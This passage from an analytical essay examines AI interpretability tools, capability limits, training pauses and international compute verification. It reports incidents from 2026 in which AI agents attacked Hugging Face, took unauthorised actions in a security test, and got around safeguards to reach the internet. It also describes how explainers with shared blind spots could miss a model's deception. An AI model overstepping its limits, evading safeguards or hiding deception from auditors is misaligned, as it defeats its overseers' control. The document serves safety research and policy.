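The calculation assumed that the tools make independent errors, but current explainers are often built from the same model. Both halves of a natural language autoencoder start as copies of the model under study, and an activation oracle is also a retrained copy. The AI systems that label features, grade explanations and run audits may also come from the same company. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles with blind spots for specific concepts. If an oracle had a blind spot for deception, an audit that relied on it to find deception could miss it.

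In the five-link chain, shared faults would make wrong reports rarer. If all five tools failed on the same 5% of cases, 95% of the reports would be right. Shared faults do harm when people treat agreement between explainers as a check. Suppose three explainers each miss a dangerous motive 10% of the time. If their errors were independent, all three would miss it in 0.1% of cases. If half of each explainer's misses came from a blind spot all three shared, their agreement would look just as reassuring, but they would all miss the motive in about 5% of cases, or 50 times as often.

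A copy of an untrustworthy model can still be a useful explainer. In the audit of Haiku 3.5, the tool began as a copy of the misaligned model and still exposed the hidden motive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that such a tool might report honestly even when the original would not, because its training rewards full descriptions of the activation. However, the weak results against fluent but false competing explanations suggest that this reward does little to keep individual claims true.

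Developers might lose little accuracy by using explainers from other companies. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models of similar size to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own and each other's behaviour. With the same training data, each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as that model predicted its own. This doesn't show that an outside model could read activations equally well, and models from different companies may still share blind spots because they learn from much of the same text. To check for this, researchers would have to plant the same fault in several models and measure how often the explainers all miss it.

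### What good assistance would change

If AI explainers keep up with stronger models, much interpretability research can wait for them, but early work on testing the explainers would still be valuable. Karvonen and colleagues found that the tools were weak on natural causes only because they could compare the tools' predictions with experimental results. Such tests are easier to design while people can still recognise a wrong explanation.

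If AI tools could keep understanding new models where humans cannot, this would most weaken the proposal to hold capability near the human peak, because that level would no longer be especially important for interpretability. Limits based on danger would still be justified, since criminals can steal or misuse a model that its developers understand perfectly. A temporary limit could also make sense if the tools needed a few months to catch up with new models.

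Safety cases would still need expiry conditions, but these would have to cover changes to the explainer as well as to the model. Bazzani and Mossing found that with extended training, their tool's reconstruction score kept improving, but the tool got worse at describing mathematical reasoning that the model had not written down. A developer that upgraded its explainer could therefore weaken the safety case for a model it had not changed. Before relying on the new version, the developer would have to retest it on faults and behaviour with known causes.

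## Whether a capability limit can last long enough to be useful

A temporary limit on AI capability could give interpretability researchers, or the AI tools that assist them, time to catch up with the newest models. How much it helps depends on how long it lasts and how much capability still grows under it. The limits developers set themselves in 2026 lasted weeks, while most estimates of the time safety research needs run to years.

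### A year or two, or more than a decade

In 2025 Amodei thought that well-enforced export controls on chips could give democratic countries a lead of one or two years, and that they could spend part of it on interpretability before building truly powerful AI. He expected interpretability to take much longer, 5 to 10 years, to become reliable. By September 2026, he hoped that a slowdown would give alignment research in general an extra year or two. He considers that time far more useful now than it would have been in 2023.

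Daniel Kokotajlo thinks the work will take much longer. He told 80,000 Hours that a few months would probably not be enough, and that even a decade probably wouldn't be if only humans did the research. One reason is that a capable, misaligned AI might hide its faults until it no longer had to, so developers can't simply test, repair and test again. He also expects several changes in how AI works on the way to superintelligence, some of which will force developers to stop and retrain from scratch, and safety measures take time too. But if a vast number of trustworthy AIs did the research, he thinks developers could plausibly finish in a few years.

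Part of this disagreement is about the goal. Amodei wants to reduce the risk greatly, while Kokotajlo wants to know how to make a superintelligence that shares people's values. Neither estimates how long it would take to understand a model at the peak. The best guide may be Anthropic's research, which took about four years, or roughly 35 times as long as six weeks, to get from its first interpretability work on language models to tracing how one concept leads to another.

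### What the 2026 pauses bought

OpenAI and Anthropic both first paused training after accidents. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic said around the start of September that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. One of the incidents behind its decision was a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports another OpenAI delay in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained access to the internet.

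Most of the changes the companies announced concerned containment. OpenAI introduced monitoring that alerts staff to worrying activity within 30 minutes and pauses the model if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment. Such measures can be ready in weeks because they don't require anyone to understand why a model tried to escape.

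On 30 November, Amodei announced another delay at Anthropic, this time without a prior accident. The company had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, from November to January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if the company isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical staff are moving from capabilities work to alignment and other safety projects. Six weeks of safety work by 100 people would add nearly 12 person-years.

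The effect on capabilities is much smaller than the length of the delay suggests. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. The project has a mathematical model of how AI progress speeds up as AI systems take over more of the research. The forecasters estimate a policy's effect by comparing when the model predicts a given capability will arrive with and without the policy. The inputs are very uncertain, so they report the median of a wide range of results.

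The estimated delay is small because Anthropic is postponing a training run while its researchers can keep improving their methods. The run that starts in January will benefit from what they learn. Two and a half days is about 6% of six weeks, so the estimate implies that roughly 94% of the expected progress still happens. Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer, but even a delay five times as long as the estimate would be under two weeks.

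Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for capabilities research may have a larger effect. Lifland estimates that if this rule applied throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The delay grows because the wait recurs with each new model. Amodei suggests that a law could start with a wait of 60 to 90 days. This would delay the first milestone by about 2 months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months, on the generous assumption that the law began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement.

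None of these measures comes close to the year or two that Amodei wants. They could still be useful practice for a longer slowdown, which is one of Lifland's reasons for welcoming the 14-day wait. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Nolan, called the summer's pauses a good first step but wanted predictable, verifiable pacing by all the leading developers instead of case-by-case decisions.

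### Spending a lead

A developer can slow down alone only until a rival catches up, unless it is willing to fall behind. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, published in November 2026, the pseudonymous critic CA23 writes that the company seems to be planning to build, as fast as possible, the most capable AI it thinks it can control, pause to use its lead for alignment research, and then go on to superintelligence. CA23 considers this plan deeply flawed, partly because Anthropic's lead will probably be less than a month when it is time to pause.

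That estimate is hard to check, but Amodei's description of the competition is close to it. He calls a six-week delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. They are also rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, so a company can delay much longer if its American competitors wait as well.

| Who slows down | Time available | What ends it |
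|---|---|---|
| Anthropic alone | Under a month, by CA23's estimate | Another American company catches up |
| All American companies | About a year, by the AI Futures Project's estimate | A Chinese company catches up |
| The United States and China | Years, possibly decades | Someone cheats, or the agreement breaks down |

The year in the middle row is longer than the American lead in capabilities, which AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts at about 4 to 8 months. The paper notes that Chinese developers depend on American progress. They use algorithms discovered in the United States and train their models on the outputs of American models, a method called distillation. If American companies stopped, Chinese companies would have less to copy, so they would take about a year to catch up.

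Even this is at the bottom of the range that Amodei hoped for in 2025, and using all of it would leave no lead. A company or country can also use a lead only once, so the timing matters. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes a fallback plan for a world without a global pause. The leading companies that take alignment seriously would wait until the last possible moment, then pause together for as long as their joint lead lasted. Their researchers could then study alignment with the help of AIs close to superintelligence. Alexander calls this plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one for that situation.

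If interpretability peaks at about human level, the last moment is a bad time for people to read models unaided. In the earlier example with invented figures, ten units of effort produced ten findings at the peak but only two well past it, so AI assistants would have to make researchers five times as productive to justify the wait. The assistants might well do so, given what Kokotajlo expects from them, but researchers would then be relying on them when they were hardest to check. A company that used up its lead at the peak would have to race through every later generation with no time in reserve.

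### How limits leak

Competitors can get past a limit by stealing a model as well as by building one. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from secure against a determined state.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, cause a similar problem even without theft. Suppose the leading company stops at some capability level, and a developer elsewhere publishes an equally capable model eight months later. Nobody can recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards or train the model further. A government that wants to keep capability at that level now has to monitor everyone with enough chips for further training. A limit on training could have prevented the model, but only if it applied to the developer that published it.

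Algorithmic progress, meaning methods that produce a stronger model from the same computation, is the most persistent weakness in a limit on computation. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that such progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A law that restricted only training runs above that threshold would not have stopped these models. Kaplan still calls computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so limits on it would have some effect.

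How fast a limit leaks depends on how fast methods improve. DeepSeek-R1 used about four times as much computation as MIRI's draft treaty would allow. At the threefold yearly improvement that the draft assumes, a developer could match R1 within the limit after

log 4 / log 3 ≈ 1.26 years

or about 15 months.

Algorithmic improvements may weaken a limit on training compute more slowly if the limit is low. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many improvements help little at a small scale and much more at a large one. In its made-up example, a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A low limit would deny developers much of the benefit of such a design. Companies still allowed to train large models would get the full benefit, so this effect helps a strict limit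 far more than a loose one.

Regulators could avoid the problem by limiting capability instead of computation. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed doing this with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the word (or piece of a word) that actually comes next at position i, its perplexity over N positions is

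exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10, and better models have lower perplexity. Better algorithms reduce perplexity just as more computation does, so developers can't use better algorithms to get around a limit on perplexity as they can with a limit on computation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure but prefers it to computation for this reason.

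According to Kaplan, Pachocki suggested that companies adopt common limits and not cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a particular milestone. This is the closest any leading developer has come to tying capability to understanding. But the proposal doesn't assume that interpretability will peak, and companies could meet the milestone with monitoring alone. A perplexity limit doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve problems by trial and error. A company could therefore stay at the limit and still make its models much more capable.

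### Agreements among companies and bills in Congress

Companies can keep rivals from catching up during a slowdown by agreeing to slow down together. *Coordinated Pausing*, an older proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes how this could work. When a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause some of its work, and the other developers would be told and pause related work too. All of them would analyse the danger and resume only after meeting safety thresholds. In the simplest version, the pause would be voluntary and public pressure would enforce it.

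Interest in coordination grew quickly in 2026. Nolan reports that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow development if necessary. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. On the day Amodei announced the latest delay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how intelligent AI may become. So far each company has set its own pauses. Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination face legal obstacles and will need government support.

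The law isn't ready to provide a lasting capability limit. In October 2026, somebody leaked a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, who said the draft left out some ideas, such as those in Amodei's essay on pacing, because they were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether and how to turn them into policy language. Six weeks later, Amodei published the outline of a law that would include a waiting period and let the government block dangerous training, internal use or release.

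Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article the newsletter Transformer published that day. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would limit releases by requiring approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Only the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which is longer than the year the United States would have before China caught up.

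A government that did want to slow American companies could use simpler means. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring them to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5% for improving capabilities. The publication requirement is meant to deter companies from secretly using the safety share for capabilities, since they would have to give the results to their competitors. Another option is to let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. Auditors inside the companies could check compliance with either rule.

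The project says a drawback of fixed shares is that they gain most of the extra time while models are still fairly weak. It would prefer to slow down later, when AI systems can help more with safety research and mistakes are more dangerous. Someone who expected interpretability to peak at human level would want much of that time earlier, and might see this as an advantage.

### Finding the chips

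Only an international agreement could provide the decade that Kokotajlo has in mind. Under Plan A, the United States and China would each have to know that the other wasn't secretly training stronger models. To verify this, they would rely on large-scale AI's need for many chips in very large buildings. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that about 99% of the relevant computing power sits in data centres large enough for countries to declare. The first verification equipment would cost billions of dollars, but less than ten billion, and would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

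*Introducing Plan A* describes how the two countries would trace the rest. The few companies that make advanced chips would sell them only to licensed customers, under inspection by both sides. Inspectors would use the customer records of manufacturers such as Nvidia and TSMC to find chips already sold. The project estimates that this would locate 98.5% of existing chips.

Kokotajlo argues that a secret project with smuggled chips couldn't keep up with the declared ones. This is convincing while the declared projects are advancing, but once they stop at the agreed level, the secret project could catch up just by continuing. Algorithmic progress would help it, especially since Plan A would publish all AI research. If algorithms improved threefold each year, the missing 1.5% of chips could do after less than four years what the world's entire stock could do at the start. This is a worst case,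 because it assumes that one project has every missing chip and that the best methods work at that scale. Even so, it suggests that inspections have to keep improving during a pause that permits research on algorithms.

Counting chips also doesn't settle what people may do with them. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical post about the plan, objects that the plan has no procedures for resolving disputes over what to prohibit. The post takes an example from Kokotajlo and colleagues, in which a Chinese company finds signs in 2031 that models could learn on the job from small amounts of data. The discovery would be worth a fortune, but the safety cases in the scenario depend on studying a model before it goes into use, and any new abilities it gained afterwards would undermine them. Even if the two governments knew where every chip was, they would still have to decide whether to allow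 this kind of learning.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the ability to make and enforce such decisions capability restraint. *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025) treats it as one of three abilities that determine whether people handle AI well. The others are making new levels of capability safe and judging how risky the next step would be. The weaker one ability is, the more people have to rely on the others. If researchers need ten years to make a model safe, restraint has to last ten years, and if nobody can tell how dangerous the next model is, restraint has to start earlier. *AI for AI safety* (2025) describes a "sweet spot" in which AI systems can greatly help with safety but can't yet overpower people. Carlsmith wants restraint to keep development there longer. His argument, like Plan A, is about what AI systems can do, not how easily people can interpret them.

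### Computing power that piles up

A long pause could make the return to full speed more dangerous. If companies keep building data centres while they hold back their models, they build up a large amount of unused potential, called an overhang. When the pause ends, someone can use all of it at once.

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* works this out for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. Plan A would pause progress in software from about 2030 but let computing power grow, by a factor of about 100 by 2033 and another 100 by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If computing power grows by a factor g, the explosion speeds up by

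5^(log₁₀ g) ≈ g^0.7

so it would be about 25 times as fast in 2033 and about 600 times as fast in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year could be over in two weeks, or in a single day.

The same formula also applies to shorter pauses. The table assumes that computing power grows about fivefold a year, the rate in Plan A for the early 2030s, and that the explosion would otherwise take 12 months.

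| Length of the pause | Growth in computing power | Time the explosion then takes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 1.2 times | 10.5 months |
| 1 year | 5 times | 3.9 months |
| 2 years | 25 times | 38 days |

On these figures, a one-year pause gives researchers a year with models that hardly change but shortens the period when AI is improving fastest by eight months. That is a good trade for someone who wants to interpret models near the peak, but it could be a loss for someone who would rather spend the time working with the strongest possible AI assistants. The table somewhat exaggerates the eight-month reduction, because companies would also have kept adding chips during an explosion that wasn't delayed.

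Plan A would make the build-up reversible through what the project calls mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in a country such as Canada. The chips would also need regular coded messages from the rival country to keep running. If either side broke the agreement, the other could shut down or destroy the new computing power, leaving both roughly where they started.

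Forethought doubts that this would work. Detecting cheating might take days, and a very fast intelligence explosion could be over by then. The cheating country might already have disabled the shutdown mechanism or copied its models elsewhere. Most seriously, the other country might not go through with it. If the United States cheated and China destroyed the American data centres, China would expect to lose its own in return. Its leaders could decide that they would lose less by racing. To prevent a quick recovery, both countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of their economies.

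Forethought therefore leans towards the opposite arrangement, in which countries stop building chip factories and data centres and let software improve slowly. Less computing power would accumulate, and countries could switch to adding hardware later if software proved the more dangerous route. Although this pause is the safest politically, it is worse for interpretability and might produce the least readable models. A developer with plenty of computing power can run large models that reason at length in ordinary words, but one with little has more reason to use smaller models that reason in neuralese, which people can't read. Forethought is unsure which arrangement is safer overall and remains sympathetic to Plan A.

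The objection also matters less to people who are already very pessimistic. If an intelligence explosion is 99% likely to cause human extinction, making it faster can't add much risk, whereas a failed pause could make things far worse if the risk without a pause is 10%.

### Amodei's reasons for not stopping

Amodei wants to slow AI development but considers stopping it "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are very large, and he believes people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop developing AI if it no longer believed the third.

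Advocates of a halt sometimes give too little weight to AI's benefits. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If he is right, a ten-year halt would lead to a very large number of deaths, and those deaths would be much more certain than the catastrophe the halt was meant to prevent. This objection is weaker against a limit near human level, because people could keep using the models they had. According to 80,000 Hours' summary of his argument, Kokotajlo expects a change on the scale of the internet over 20 years even if AI is frozen at its mid-2026 level. The loss from a limit would then be whatever stronger models could do for medicine beyond what those models can.

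His point about authoritarian states applies most clearly to a company or country that stops alone. Alexander makes a related argument against the view that a careful company must stop regardless of what its rivals do. If the race continues without it, the company has given up the lead it could have used to work on alignment and has no further influence on the outcome. But Amodei doesn't treat competition with China as a reason to ignore safety. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. Amodei supports three bills on export controls and chip security for that purpose.

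Lifland accepts that China matters but draws a different conclusion. He doesn't think people are a year or two away from knowing how to align a superintelligence, even with AI's help. He thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, longer than any American lead could last, so it probably requires an agreement with China. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible to show that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China proved determined to race regardless, he thinks American companies should resume as slowly as they could without losing the race.

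The two positions are closest on what to do during the first year. The AI Futures Project argues that American companies are so easy to steal from that racing ahead could give China the strongest models soon after the companies finish them. If the companies slowed down and used the time to secure their weights, they might have a larger lead when it mattered most. Anthropic says better security is one of the two purposes of its current delay.
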